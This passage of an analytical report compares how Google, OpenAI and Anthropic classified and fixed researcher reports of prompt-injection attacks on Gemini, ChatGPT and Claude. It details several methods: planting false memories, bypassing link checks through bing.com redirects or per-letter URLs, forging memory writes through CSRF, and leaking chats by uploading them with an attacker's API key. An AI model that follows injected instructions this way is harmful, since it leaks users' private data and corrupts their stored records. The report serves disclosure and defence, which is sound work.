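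The method also combines likelihood with impact. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. The team gave nearly all the attacks 3 for needing only ordinary equipment, 3 for unlimited opportunity, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare, 2 for needing the skills of someone with a bachelor's degree in computing, 2 for requiring the victim's email address and 2 for relying on something users do often. The average is 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or more counts as very likely. Impact is the worst result on four scales, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm.

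Ten of the 14 scenarios posed a high, very high or critical risk by this method (the paper gives the share as 73%, but it is 71%). Only memory poisoning posed a low risk. The team had set out to show that the industry underestimates such attacks, but it agreed with Google that false memories do little harm. It considered the attack very likely, however, whereas Google had called the likelihood low.

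The low score is questionable because the paper rates the attack's impact inconsistently. Nassi and colleagues describe the psychological effect of the disinformation as minor in the text but negligible in their summary table. Under their ratings, a very likely attack is a low risk if its impact is negligible and a medium risk if its impact is minor. They rated spam delivered through a calendar invitation, which had a minor impact, as a medium risk.

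They also scored memory poisoning for only one outcome, disinformation, and rated its financial impact as negligible. But their example of a poisoned memory is a standing instruction to recommend investing in a crowdfunding project. On their scale, losing $500 by following that advice would count as a moderate financial impact, which would make the risk high. Like Google's table, their scales don't directly measure the alteration of a stored record, so the rating depends on which consequence the assessor imagines.

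Google took the report as a whole very seriously. It asked for 90 days to prepare mitigations, and its Abuse and AI reward team followed up with questions and a meeting. In its statement for the paper, Google said it had moved several teams onto the problem and accelerated existing work. It expanded its use of confirmations for sensitive operations, improved its detection of suspicious web addresses and deployed a classifier, a separate model meant to filter out malicious instructions. Expert Insights' *Google’s Gemini AI Agent Tricked By Malicious Calendar Invites* adds that the research team received a bounty.

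The confirmations covered operations on Workspace data, interactions between applications and the control of devices. Google did not mention saved info. The researchers had recommended that Gemini be unable to update saved info once a tool has brought outside data into a conversation. This rule would be firmer than a classifier because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text, but it would also make it harder for a user to have Gemini remember something from an email. The team estimated that this rule and their other proposals together would reduce the risk from memory poisoning to very low, but did not test them.

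### Does delayed invocation still work?

*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a follow-up from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair worked, provides the best evidence on whether Google's defences held. This time the researcher attacked Gemini's voice assistant through message notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Plain delayed tool invocation no longer worked. Gemini refused every hidden instruction to open a window after the user's next "yes" or "thanks".

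The researcher then worked out, by trial and error, that the new defence probably compared the user's reply with Gemini's last message. If Gemini had just asked whether to open the window, a "yes" was enough for it to go ahead. The next version of the attack therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a form the user would not hear or understand, and also ask a harmless question that the user would. When the user answered the harmless question, the defence accepted the answer as permission for the hidden request.

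In the demonstration, this variant also made Gemini permanently save a false name for the user in its long-term memory. It could also make Gemini create a scheduled task that read out the user's recent messages every evening. Because Gemini's memory belongs to the user's account, an entry planted through a phone could affect conversations on a tablet or smart speaker.

SafeBreach's account also suggests that Google may have strengthened its protection of memory earlier. During the invitation research, delayed invocation triggered every other tool the team tried, but it did not make Gemini save memories or schedule recurring actions. The researcher suspected a stricter check on these long-term features. Rehberger had succeeded with a similar technique in December 2024, so Google's product team may have fixed his finding, a possibility the ticket had left open. The two tests may also have involved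 different versions of Gemini. Google has not said which explanation is correct.

SafeBreach reported the new variant on August 17, 2025, and Google confirmed on November 14 that improvements to its classifier had stopped it. By then, neither form of delayed invocation that SafeBreach had tried still worked. The bypass still shows a weakness in having the model ask for permission in its reply, because an attacker who controls part of the reply can control the question. A dialog box that the app generates, with the exact text of the proposed memory, would be much harder to disguise.

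In January 2026 the security company Miggo got past Google's defences with another calendar invitation, according to TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026). The separate model that Google uses to detect malicious prompts did not flag the invitation's instructions, which could expose private calendar data in an event's description. Google added further mitigations after that report. The attack leaked data and did not involve saved info.

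### A price for manipulated context

Google replaced its reward rules for AI flaws while SafeBreach's report was still open. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program on October 6, 2025. The new program took over AI issues from the Abuse programme and put abuse and security rewards under a single set of rules. Google still wanted reports of harmful or false content, but through each product's feedback button, which records details its safety teams need for retraining, such as the model version.

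News reports differ on how the new programme treats prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* puts it out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. heise online's *Google* lists, among the qualifying bugs, injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. The two reports are compatible if Google judges an injection by its effect. An injection that only makes Gemini write something odd would then be a content issue, while one that alters an account or leaks data could earn a reward. On that reading, Google kept its old criterion for invisible injections when it changed the rules.

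The rules have two security categories, S1 and S2, and six abuse categories, A1 to A6. (The S2 category is unrelated to the S2 severity that Google gave Tenable's browsing report.) S1 covers rogue actions, which are attacks that change a victim's account or data, and S2 covers the theft of sensitive data. That May, Google's security engineers had already named these two dangers as the key risks of AI agents in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025). The abuse categories include phishing, model theft and "context manipulation", which corresponds to the persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment in SecurityWeek's summary of the scope. The reported example of context manipulation is a calendar invitation that makes an assistant store false information.

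The maximum reward depends on the category and the product. For flagship products (including the Gemini apps, Google Search and the main Workspace applications), SecurityWeek gives a maximum of $20,000 for rogue actions and $15,000 for data theft. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* gives a maximum of $5,000 for context manipulation. Bonuses for a report's quality and novelty can raise the top payment to $30,000, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* also notes. The reward cuts that SecurityWeek reported in 2026 concerned Chrome, so they are no reason to think the AI rewards have changed.

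The new category is a clear improvement for researchers who report planted memories. Under the Abuse rules, a report needed a high score on one scale and at least a medium score on the other to earn $5,000, and Rehberger's had scored low on both. The new programme lists this type of attack with its own reward, so a researcher no longer has to persuade a triager that a false memory is more than a content problem. But $5,000 is the maximum, and a panel could still pay much less for an attack that needs the victim's help.

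Google has also continued to treat a manipulated context as abuse, so the boundary between abuse and rogue actions is important, but it is not very clear. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* defines a rogue action as a tool operation that does not match the user's intent, explicitly including those caused by indirect prompt injection. A memory injection meets that definition exactly. The reward rules seem to require more, since heise online describes the qualifying changes as ones that compromise the victim's security or do something undesirable, such as opening smart shutters because of a calendar entry.

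A single panel now reviews every report and, according to SecurityWeek, pays the highest reward available across the security and abuse tables. A researcher can therefore argue for both categories at once. A planted memory that gives the user a false age would probably count as context manipulation. One that later made Gemini delete files or open a window could reasonably be classed as a rogue action, for which the maximum reward is reportedly four times as high. Researchers therefore have a financial reason to demonstrate what a planted memory can make Gemini do.

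## ChatGPT, 2025: the Tenable, LayerX and Radware reports

Between December 2024 and October 2025, three security companies reported different ways of planting memories in ChatGPT. Tenable got text from web comments into memory and used it to leak data. LayerX reported that a hostile web page could write to memory through the user's browser, and showed ChatGPT adding malicious code to a script as a result. Radware's attack, ZombieAgent, used a shared file to plant memories that kept leaking data. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent and at least one of the flaws that Tenable found, but there is no public record of a fix for Tenable's memory write. LayerX published its finding without mentioning a fix.

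### From a comment section to memory

By late 2024 ChatGPT seems to have had some protection against hostile web pages. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT usually does not open a page itself but passes it to a less capable model called SearchGPT, which reads the page and returns an answer. SearchGPT cannot see the user's memories. When Tenable's researchers saved a memory asking for emojis in every reply, SearchGPT's answers did not follow it. A hostile page might therefore mislead SearchGPT, but in theory it could not reach anything private.

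The weakness was that ChatGPT reads SearchGPT's output. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* explains that a web page could make SearchGPT include instructions for ChatGPT in its answer. These instructions then appeared in ChatGPT's own side of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed them, including one to save a memory.

An attacker could carry out the attack through a comment on someone else's website. Tenable's researchers set up blogs with dummy content, left a malicious comment under a post and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. A comment under a popular article could reach everyone who asked an assistant to summarise it, which is relevant to Google's argument that planting memories in Gemini was not a scalable form of abuse. Tenable tested only its own blogs, so it did not measure how many such comments would survive moderation on a real news site,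 but the potential reach is much greater than that of a document each victim has to upload.

In another version, the user only had to ask a question. The researchers built a site about a niche topic. The site sent the hostile instructions to SearchGPT and harmless text to other visitors, so that search engines would still index it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the topic, SearchGPT found the site and followed the instructions.

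ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when it saved the planted entry, as it had in Rehberger's tests. But the user might not see the instructions that caused the save, because a bug in the ChatGPT website hid any text after the first word on a code block's opening line. ChatGPT could still read the hidden text.

### The bing.com bypass

Tenable's planted memory made ChatGPT try to leak private information with every reply. To make this work, the researchers had to get past url_safe, the check OpenAI introduced in 2023 for links and images in replies. They found that the result depended partly on the domain's trust level, and that url_safe approved every address on bing.com.

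That was a problem because each Bing search result links to a bing.com tracking address, which forwards the browser to the real site. Any site in Bing's index, including an attacker's, therefore has an address that url_safe would approve. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* compares this to an open redirect, a web flaw in which a trusted site forwards visitors anywhere.

Altering a tracking address breaks it, so the researchers could not add private text to the end. They got Bing to index a separate page for each letter and had ChatGPT display the matching links one after another, much as Rehberger had spelled out a word in 2023. Tenable acknowledged that, while it was waiting for OpenAI, Rehberger had published a similar bypass.

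### Three months without an answer

Tenable reported the bing.com bypass by email on December 10, 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it the same day. The memory write was harder to submit. On December 23 Tenable asked for a security contact and received an automatic reply pointing to Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's bug bounty program. On December 30 Tenable said it could not use that platform, but its published timeline doesn't give a reason. OpenAI referred it there again and called the bounty "the only way for us to assist you". Later that day an OpenAI employee confirmed that Tenable was writing to the correct address, and Tenable sent its full report.

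On January 3, 2025, OpenAI added another person to the conversation. Tenable asked for an update six times between January 12 and March 16, and its timeline lists no reply.

OpenAI's silence about the planted memory probably had more to do with how it handled Tenable's emails than with what it thought of memory. It treated the bing.com report the same way, adding someone on January 3 and then sending no recorded reply, even though that report concerned the failure of a security control and a route for stealing data. This makes it less likely that OpenAI again considered a planted memory to be outside the scope of security, as it had when it closed Rehberger's report in May 2024.

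Neither timeline gives a label or a severity from OpenAI. Tenable itself rated both flaws medium.

### What OpenAI had fixed by November

Tenable published all seven of its findings on November 5, 2025. It said it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of them, but did not say which. Its press release, which KBI.Media republished as *Seven Critical Vulnerabilities Open ChatGPT to Data Theft and Hijacking*, said OpenAI had fixed some issues and not others. Tenable's three separate advisories are more specific, and only one records a fix.

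| Flaw | What it allowed | Fix on record |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in web comments | Misleading SearchGPT when a user asks for a summary | None specified |
| Instructions on a site in the search results | Misleading SearchGPT when a user asks a question | None specified |
| Prompt inside a ChatGPT link | Submitting the attacker's prompt when a user clicks | July 2025 |
| bing.com tracking links | Getting an attacker's address past url_safe | None in the advisory |
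| Conversation injection | Passing instructions from SearchGPT to ChatGPT | None specified |
| Hidden text in code blocks | Concealing the instructions from the user | None specified |
| Memory injection | Keeping the instructions for later conversations | None; the advisory calls it unpatched |

The timelines in the advisories on the bing.com links and the memory write end in March 2025, so OpenAI could have fixed either flaw between then and November. In Embrace The Red, Rehberger reports that OpenAI strengthened url_safe around August 2025 and stopped the attacks he had demonstrated. There is no similar evidence for the memory write. Tenable repeated several of its attacks on the newer GPT-5, but the memory attack it published ran on GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the memory write still worked on GPT-5.

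The fix that Tenable did record was for a feature that let anyone make a link that opened ChatGPT with a question already filled in, which ChatGPT then submitted automatically. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) rates this flaw high, above the memory write. The victim only had to click the link, and did not have to ask for a summary. One of Tenable's example links made ChatGPT change how it answered and save that change to memory, so the flaw could also be used to inject memories.

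OpenAI responded much faster this time. Tenable reported the flaw on April 15, 2025, and wrote again on April 21. The next day OpenAI had a fix running for 1% of users, and by April 30 everyone had it. On May 6 Tenable found that the attack still worked, and OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. OpenAI announced the final version of the fix on July 11, three days before Tenable planned to publish.

The final fix improved url_safe and used the Sec-Fetch-Site header to restrict automatic submission. Browsers add this header to a request to indicate whether it came from the same site, another site or directly from the user. OpenAI can therefore recognise a click on somebody else's page without judging whether a prompt's wording is malicious. This standard web defence is also relevant to the flaw that LayerX reported three months later.

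### LayerX and the forged request

In October 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. About a week later LayerX, which sells browser security, announced a vulnerability in ChatGPT's web service. The flaw affected people using any browser, but LayerX called it the first vulnerability affecting Atlas.

LayerX described its attack as cross-site request forgery (CSRF). When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a piece of data that identifies them, and the browser sends it back with later requests. If the user then visits a malicious page, that page can make the browser send a request to the first site. If the browser attaches the cookie, the site treats the request as the user's own. Attackers have typically used this to change an account's email address or make a purchase. LayerX's forged request put hidden instructions into ChatGPT's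 memory. The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) quotes LayerX's head of research, Michelle Levy, describing the attack as "chaining a standard CSRF to a memory write".

Web developers have several reliable defences against CSRF. A site can include a secret value in its own pages and reject any request that lacks it, because other sites cannot read it. It can also set its cookies so that browsers don't attach them to requests from other sites, or check a header such as Sec-Fetch-Site. None of these defences depends on a language model distinguishing instructions from data, so OpenAI's reason for excluding model-safety issues from its bounty does not apply to CSRF.

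LayerX withheld the technical details to prevent people from copying the attack, so it is less clear what its request did. *LayerX Exposes Critical Flaw in OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (Underhill, 2025) describes a request to ChatGPT's backend that could modify the stored memory. The request may have changed the memory directly, or it may have submitted a prompt that led the model to save the entry, as Tenable's link did. The defect would be in the website either way, but in the second case the model would also have played a part in the memory write, and the protection OpenAI had added in July would not have covered every route.

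The forged request did not take over a computer by itself, although LayerX said that the attack could execute remote code and give an attacker control of the user's systems. In LayerX's demonstration, a user asked ChatGPT for a script, and because of the planted memory ChatGPT added a line that would download code from the attacker's server. The user would still have to run the script. ChatGPT also displayed a warning, although LayerX thought it would be easy to miss. The risk is serious for people who run generated code without reading it.

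LayerX also tested how well Atlas blocked malicious web pages. Atlas let through 97 of 103 (94%), compared with 53% for Chrome and 47% for Edge. LayerX said this left Atlas users up to 90% more exposed, although by its own figures Atlas let through 78% more attacks than Chrome and twice as many as Edge. LayerX sells browser protection, and its results measure the chance of reaching a malicious page, not the flaw in ChatGPT. Its more relevant point is that Atlas users are logged in to ChatGPT by default, so a forged request is more likely to carry a valid cookie.

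LayerX said it had reported the flaw to OpenAI but did not say when, how OpenAI replied or whether the flaw was fixed. The Hacker News, Underhill and ITPro's *Cyber researchers have already identified several big security vulnerabilities on OpenAI’s Atlas* all covered the announcement without a response from OpenAI. Four days before the announcement, Fortune (2025) had asked OpenAI about prompt injection in Atlas. OpenAI pointed Fortune to comments by its security chief, Dane Stuckey, who mentioned systems for blocking attack campaigns, a mode in which ChatGPT acts without the user's logins, and another that requires the user to watch it work on sensitive sites. These measures concern what an agent does while browsing and would not obviously stop another site from forging a request to ChatGPT. OpenAI may have fixed the flaw on its servers without announcing it.

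A later case better shows how OpenAI handles an ordinary web flaw. Goyal (2026), in *Do the Math*, reported that a shared ChatGPT conversation could run an attacker's code in the account of anyone who opened the link. The code could read private chats and act as the user. Goyal's team found the flaw in October 2026. OpenAI rated it P1, Bugcrowd's most urgent level, and fixed it on October 26. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, gives the bounty as $5,000 and considers it a bit low. This flaw was more powerful than the one LayerX reported, so the two reports did not necessarily deserve equal urgency. But nobody had to decide whether the model had misbehaved, which was the difficulty with Rehberger's first report.

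### ZombieAgent

Radware's attack followed ShadowLeak, which the company had reported earlier in 2025. In ShadowLeak, a single email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from the user's Gmail inbox to an attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network could not detect it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from modifying web addresses, so it could no longer add private text to an attacker's link. Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, got around this by supplying a ready-made address for each letter and digit, with numbered versions to keep the characters in order.

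To make the leak permanent, Babo needed to plant a memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two restrictions that OpenAI already had in place:

- ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had used a connector, which is a link to an outside service such as Gmail or Google Drive.
- ChatGPT could not open an attacker's web address that came from memory.

The restriction on connectors limited memory writes as well as leaks. In May 2024, Rehberger had used a Google Drive document to plant false memories. By September 2025, according to Radware, ChatGPT would not use its memory after reading from such a service. OpenAI had apparently decided that combining connectors with memory was dangerous enough to restrict in the product, though it has not said when or why it did so.

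The restriction did not cover files that the user shared directly with ChatGPT, so a hostile file could still create, change or delete memories. It also did not stop ChatGPT from loading its memory first and then using a connector. Babo's file planted an instruction to look up a particular email from the attacker whenever the user wrote something. The email contained the web addresses for the leak, and ChatGPT could open them because they came from Gmail and not from memory. Another planted instruction made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentioned, which gave the attacker more to steal later.

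Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, causing ChatGPT to give harmful advice. This attack damaged only the integrity of the record and did not require leaking any data. Radware mentioned it in one sentence of a report mostly about data theft, so OpenAI's handling of the report does not show how it would have classified the altered medical history alone.

Babo submitted the report through Bugcrowd on September 26, 2025. Bugcrowd asked for more details within two hours, and on September 30 it confirmed that it had reproduced the attack and forwarded the report to OpenAI. After Radware asked about progress, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again on October 28. OpenAI fixed the problem on December 16, 81 days after the report, and Radware published on January 8, 2026. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* gives the same date for the fix.

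Tenable had waited about as long for any answer to its report of a memory write. Using Bugcrowd probably helped Radware, since someone there had to reproduce the attack and pass the report on. Radware had also shown that its attack could steal email, which is worse than what most memory attacks can do. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how much the reporting route mattered and how much the severity of the harm did.

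Neither Radware nor the news reports describe what OpenAI changed in December. It might have blocked the prepared addresses, stopped shared files from writing to memory, or closed the path from memory to connectors. Only the second change would have prevented the medical attack. ChatGPT's memory can now draw on connected apps for some users, so the strict separation Radware described no longer seems to apply as a general rule.

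### What the link defence covers

In its January 28, 2026 post about links, OpenAI explains that it now checks exact addresses against its crawler's records because an address on a trusted site can redirect to an attacker's site, so a list of trusted sites is not enough. Tenable's bing.com links worked this way. If the crawler has not seen an address, ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user before opening it.

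OpenAI promises only that this check will prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. Rehberger points out that an attacker whose website has enough indexed pages can still get the agent to spell out data one address at a time. With thousands of pages, each address could stand for a longer piece of information. He suggests that ChatGPT could make this harder by refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. He also warns that OpenAI's developers might forget to apply the check to a new feature, as happened with the macOS app in 2024.

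Leaks have continued to appear in new features. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw in ChatGPT's web page preview that let hostile content send out chat data even in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting with tighter restrictions. The flaw has since been patched.

The defence does not cover memory writes, so a planted instruction to leak data would stay in memory even if the defence blocked every attempt to carry it out. The instruction could start working again if someone found a new way past the defence. The defence would not help with a false medical history, because ChatGPT can give bad advice without opening a link.

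## Anthropic and the Claude chat assistant: memory writes and data leaks sorted differently

Anthropic's disclosure programme classified two of Rehberger's reports about Claude as model-safety issues. The October 2025 report showed that private chats could be sent out of a user's account, and Anthropic admitted within a week that the programme should not have closed it. The March 2026 report showed that an image could plant false facts in Claude's memory, and Rehberger mentions no similar admission about it. Other researchers reported leaks of Claude's stored chats and memories in March and July 2026, and Anthropic fixed at least part of each problem.

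### An image that writes to memory

In *The Memory Heist*, the developer Ayush Paul (2026) describes two main ways that Claude's chat assistant remembers. A daily process condenses the user's recent chats into a few paragraphs, and the software adds these to every new conversation. Claude can also search the full history of past chats when it needs to. Another tool lets Claude record edits to what it remembers when the user asks, such as adding a new job or leaving out a subject.

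Rehberger's attack, described in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, used this editing tool. He had ChatGPT draw a puzzle whose solution was a false fact about the user, then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to analyze the image. While working on the puzzle, Claude checked the existing memory entries and added four more, recording that the user was called Neo, was 43, worked as an astronaut at NASA, and liked ice cream and cookies. Rehberger used a new paid account for the test because his own was full of conversations about prompt injection that might have affected the result.

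Rehberger ran the test ten times, and Claude saved the false facts in five runs. In every run, it either detected a possible injection or questioned whether it should store the information. With only ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Even 20% is much higher than the rates in *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 post by Anthropic's engineers. On a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, single attempts against Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and attackers who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded 5 to 6% of the time. The results are compatible because Rehberger measured a single attack that he had built to make Claude save false facts.

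Claude's suspicion is some progress, but it failed to protect the user in half the runs. Rehberger adds that Opus models are more susceptible to prompt injection when they reason before answering than when they don't. A program outside the model could make better use of the suspicion, for example by holding back a memory write whenever Claude's reasoning mentions a possible attack.

The editing tool has a defence against planted memories. Its instructions, which Rehberger reproduces, tell Claude never to store passwords and similar data, and to "never store verbatim commands", such as an instruction to open a certain web address on every message. That example closely resembles SpAIware, the attack that made ChatGPT leak conversations in 2024, and Rehberger wondered whether Anthropic had added the line in response to that kind of research. He found standing instructions harder to plant than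 facts.

Unlike OpenAI's url_safe, this defence applies to the memory write itself. But it is only an instruction to the model, so it relies on the model's judgement, which the attacker is trying to mislead. It also doesn't cover false facts, such as a planted job at NASA or a planted drug allergy, because they aren't commands. The false allergy could do far more harm than the false job.

The same instructions tell Claude to check with the user before removing or replacing an entry, but not before adding one. This is sensible for ordinary use, because an unwanted addition destroys nothing, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who only wants to add something. Anthropic could require the same check for additions when a conversation contains outside content. OpenAI worries that people click through frequent prompts, and the engineers' post offers some support for this, reporting that users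 of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of prompts. Memory edits are presumably much rarer than coding commands, though, so users might review them more carefully.

### Why the March report ended in a mailbox

Rehberger submitted the finding through HackerOne in March 2026. The ten runs probably came later, because one planted entry gives the user's age as of April 2026 and he had built the original demonstration for Opus 4.6. The programme closed the ticket as a safety issue and encouraged him to send his research to modelbugbounty, Anthropic's mailbox for model-safety reports. He did, and says he never got a response.

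Anthropic's policy then in force, dated February 23 (Anthropic, 2026), covered technical vulnerabilities in the company's websites and applications, such as misconfigurations, SQL injection and cross-site request forgery. It excluded adversarial testing of models and "content issues with model prompts and responses". Both exclusions arguably applied, because Rehberger had tested a model adversarially and the immediate result was text that the model had written.

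But the text went into the user's account, not just a reply, and would affect later conversations. Neither exclusion mentions this. The policy also made all its exclusions subject to Anthropic's discretion, so a triager could have accepted the report without breaking the rules. As with OpenAI's closure in 2024, the label is defensible under the policy's wording but describes the flaw poorly.

The label affected what Rehberger could expect from Anthropic. For vulnerability reports, the policy promised an acknowledgement within three business days and best efforts to keep the researcher informed. For safety issues and jailbreaks, it gave an email address and asked for enough detail to reproduce the problem, but did not separately promise a reply. Anthropic has offered money for some safety findings. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced up to $25,000 for universal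 jailbreaks, meaning ways around the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That programme did not cover planted memories.

On May 7, 2026, Anthropic stopped accepting reports under the old policy and directed researchers to its bug bounty. The bounty rules posted that day limit the programme to "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code". They exclude issues with model content and responses, including jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and list the same mailbox for these. These rules appeared after Rehberger's case was closed, so they cannot explain the closure, though the case fits the division they make. Under the rules, an update does not apply to vulnerabilities disclosed before it.

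The new rules also don't clearly settle whether a planted memory is a safety issue or a security vulnerability. The model initiates the save, but Anthropic's code stores the entry and loads it into later conversations. The listed exclusions concern the content of a model's responses, and the rules mention neither memory nor prompt injection. They do allow researchers to combine several flaws in one report when needed to show the impact. Someone who found another memory write could therefore submit it together with a data leak, as Rehberger did with ChatGPT in June 2024.

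### Closed after an hour, accepted after five days

The October 2025 report came soon after Anthropic gave network access to Claude's sandbox, an isolated computer where Claude can run programs for the user. By default, the sandbox could connect only to a short list of sites, mostly for downloading software packages. The list also included Anthropic's API, which developers' programs use to access Claude.

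Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains why that was dangerous. Anthropic's API lets customers upload files to their accounts, and the API key sent with each request determines which account receives the file. Rehberger planted instructions and his own API key in a document. When the user asked Claude about the document, Claude retrieved the user's last conversation, wrote it to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB. Claude refused many versions of the attack, and Rehberger had to disguise the instructions before the attack worked reliably.

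Rehberger reported this on October 25. The programme closed the ticket an hour later, calling the issue "explicitly out of scope" and explaining that it was a model-safety issue. Rehberger objected that it was a security vulnerability because the default network setting could expose private information. He suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, a rule that would work even if an attacker had completely fooled the model.

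On October 30 he updated his post to say Anthropic had confirmed that data leaks of this kind were in scope and that the programme should not have closed the report. It blamed a "process hiccup". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, Anthropic told him this after he had published the attack. The publicity may have helped, and a researcher with fewer readers might have waited longer for a correction.

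Anthropic did not update its policy to reflect the correction. The version in force in October already excluded content issues and adversarial testing of models, and the February 2026 version repeated both exclusions word for word. Its main addition was a requirement to validate each finding and supply a working demonstration. In March, the policy still contained no statement that leaks caused by prompt injection were in scope and no guidance on memory.

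Anthropic had also warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and it advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. This left much of the risk with users, who would have had to recognise a malicious upload as it happened. Rehberger thought people might reasonably assume the restricted default setting was safe.

### The upload route stays open

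The same method still worked after Anthropic accepted the report. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor used the same kind of upload to steal files from Cowork, an agent that works with files on the user's computer. Anthropic had released Cowork two days earlier. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* says that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's flaw but not fixed it. The stolen files contained financial figures and partial social security numbers, and the attack did not require the user's approval.

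In March, Elad Luz of the security company Oasis Security published a chain of attacks that used the upload route again, this time in the Claude chat assistant. Luz (2026), in *Claudy Day*, combines it with two other flaws:

- A link could open Claude with a message already filled in. The link could also carry instructions that did not appear in the message box but reached Claude when the user pressed Enter.
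- An address on claude.com forwarded visitors to any site without checking it. An attacker could therefore buy a Google ad that displayed the trusted claude.com address and led to the prepared link.

The full technical report, *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026), shows how much Claude's record of past chats increased the damage. In the demonstration, the hidden text made Claude find and upload something the user had previously written about health. An attacker could also ask for a profile of the user or for a conversation about a particular merger. Claudy Day extracted private data from what Claude could recall without altering any memory, and the whole attack took place in one conversation.

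Anthropic had fixed the hidden-instructions flaw by the time Luz published. The post, as updated on May 27, still said the company was addressing the other two flaws. Oasis Security's later report on the Claude Desktop app, *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, says Anthropic has since dealt with the redirect, but still describes the upload route as working on a default installation. The report also describes a new flaw, in which the desktop app submitted a prompt as soon as the user clicked a link, without the user pressing Enter. Anthropic fixed this too, and the user must again send the prompt.

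The upload route is best documented publicly for Cowork. In a May 2026 post, Anthropic's engineers describe a leak, reported by an outside party, in which Claude uploaded a user's files with an attacker's key. Their network filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was Anthropic. They added a proxy, a program that inspects outgoing traffic, which now rejects any request without Cowork's own session token. This is close to what Rehberger had recommended in October. The post does not mention a similar fix for the chat assistant.

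It does, however, call the network filter's failure Anthropic's "most consequential incident". The programme had closed the first public report of the same technique after an hour.

### A remembered name, one letter at a time

In July 2026, Paul set out to use only an ordinary user's tools to steal what Claude remembered. He chose the one that opens web pages, and his attack needed neither the code environment nor an upload. Anthropic had designed the web tool to guard against leaks. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Claude could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned.

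Claude could, however, follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and gave Claude a pretext to spell out the user's name by following the links. Schwartzman and Tenable had used similar prepared addresses against ChatGPT. Paul obtained his own name, home city and employer, while the conversation on screen looked normal. The site showed the trap only to Claude, so a person who checked the address would not have seen it.

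Anthropic removed Claude's ability to follow links found on the pages it fetches. This makes browsing somewhat less useful and leaves the memories unchanged. Paul considers the memory system secure and sees the danger in combining it with an agent that can browse the web. That reasonably describes his own attack, but Rehberger's puzzle had shown that an outsider could also write to the memory.

Paul received no bounty because Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. Under its bounty rules of May 7, Anthropic pays only for the first of several duplicate reports, but the rules do not address flaws that employees find themselves. Extending the principle to those flaws is understandable, since Anthropic would otherwise pay for information it already had. However, an outside researcher cannot check such a claim, and the flaw had not been fixed when Paul used it. It is unclear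 from the refusal whether Anthropic considered the flaw a security vulnerability, although the fix suggests that it did.

### How far the comparison goes

| Report | Effect on the user | First known response | Fix on record | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File upload, October 2025 | Past chats copied to an attacker | Closed as a model-safety issue, then acknowledged as in scope | Cowork by May 2026; none announced for chat | None mentioned |
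| Image puzzle, March 2026 | False facts added to memory | Closed as a safety issue | None announced | None mentioned |
| Claudy Day, March 2026 | Past chats copied to an attacker | Label not published | Hidden instructions, later the redirect | None mentioned |
| Link-following, July 2026 | Remembered personal details leaked | Already known internally | Link-following removed | None |

In all four cases, content from an outsider led Claude to misuse one of its tools. That alone did not make a report a model-safety issue, or the October report would have stayed closed. Anthropic put data leaks in scope as a class, whatever part the model played in them. This is better evidence than the two ChatGPT reports from 2024, because OpenAI never explained why it treated them differently.

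The October case also helps show whether a company accepts a leak report because of the harm or because the leak is easy to fix, which the ChatGPT reports left unclear. Anthropic accepted the file-upload report in October, but the route still worked in Cowork in January and in chat in March. Anthropic therefore seems more likely to have accepted the report because of the loss of private data than because a quick fix was available.

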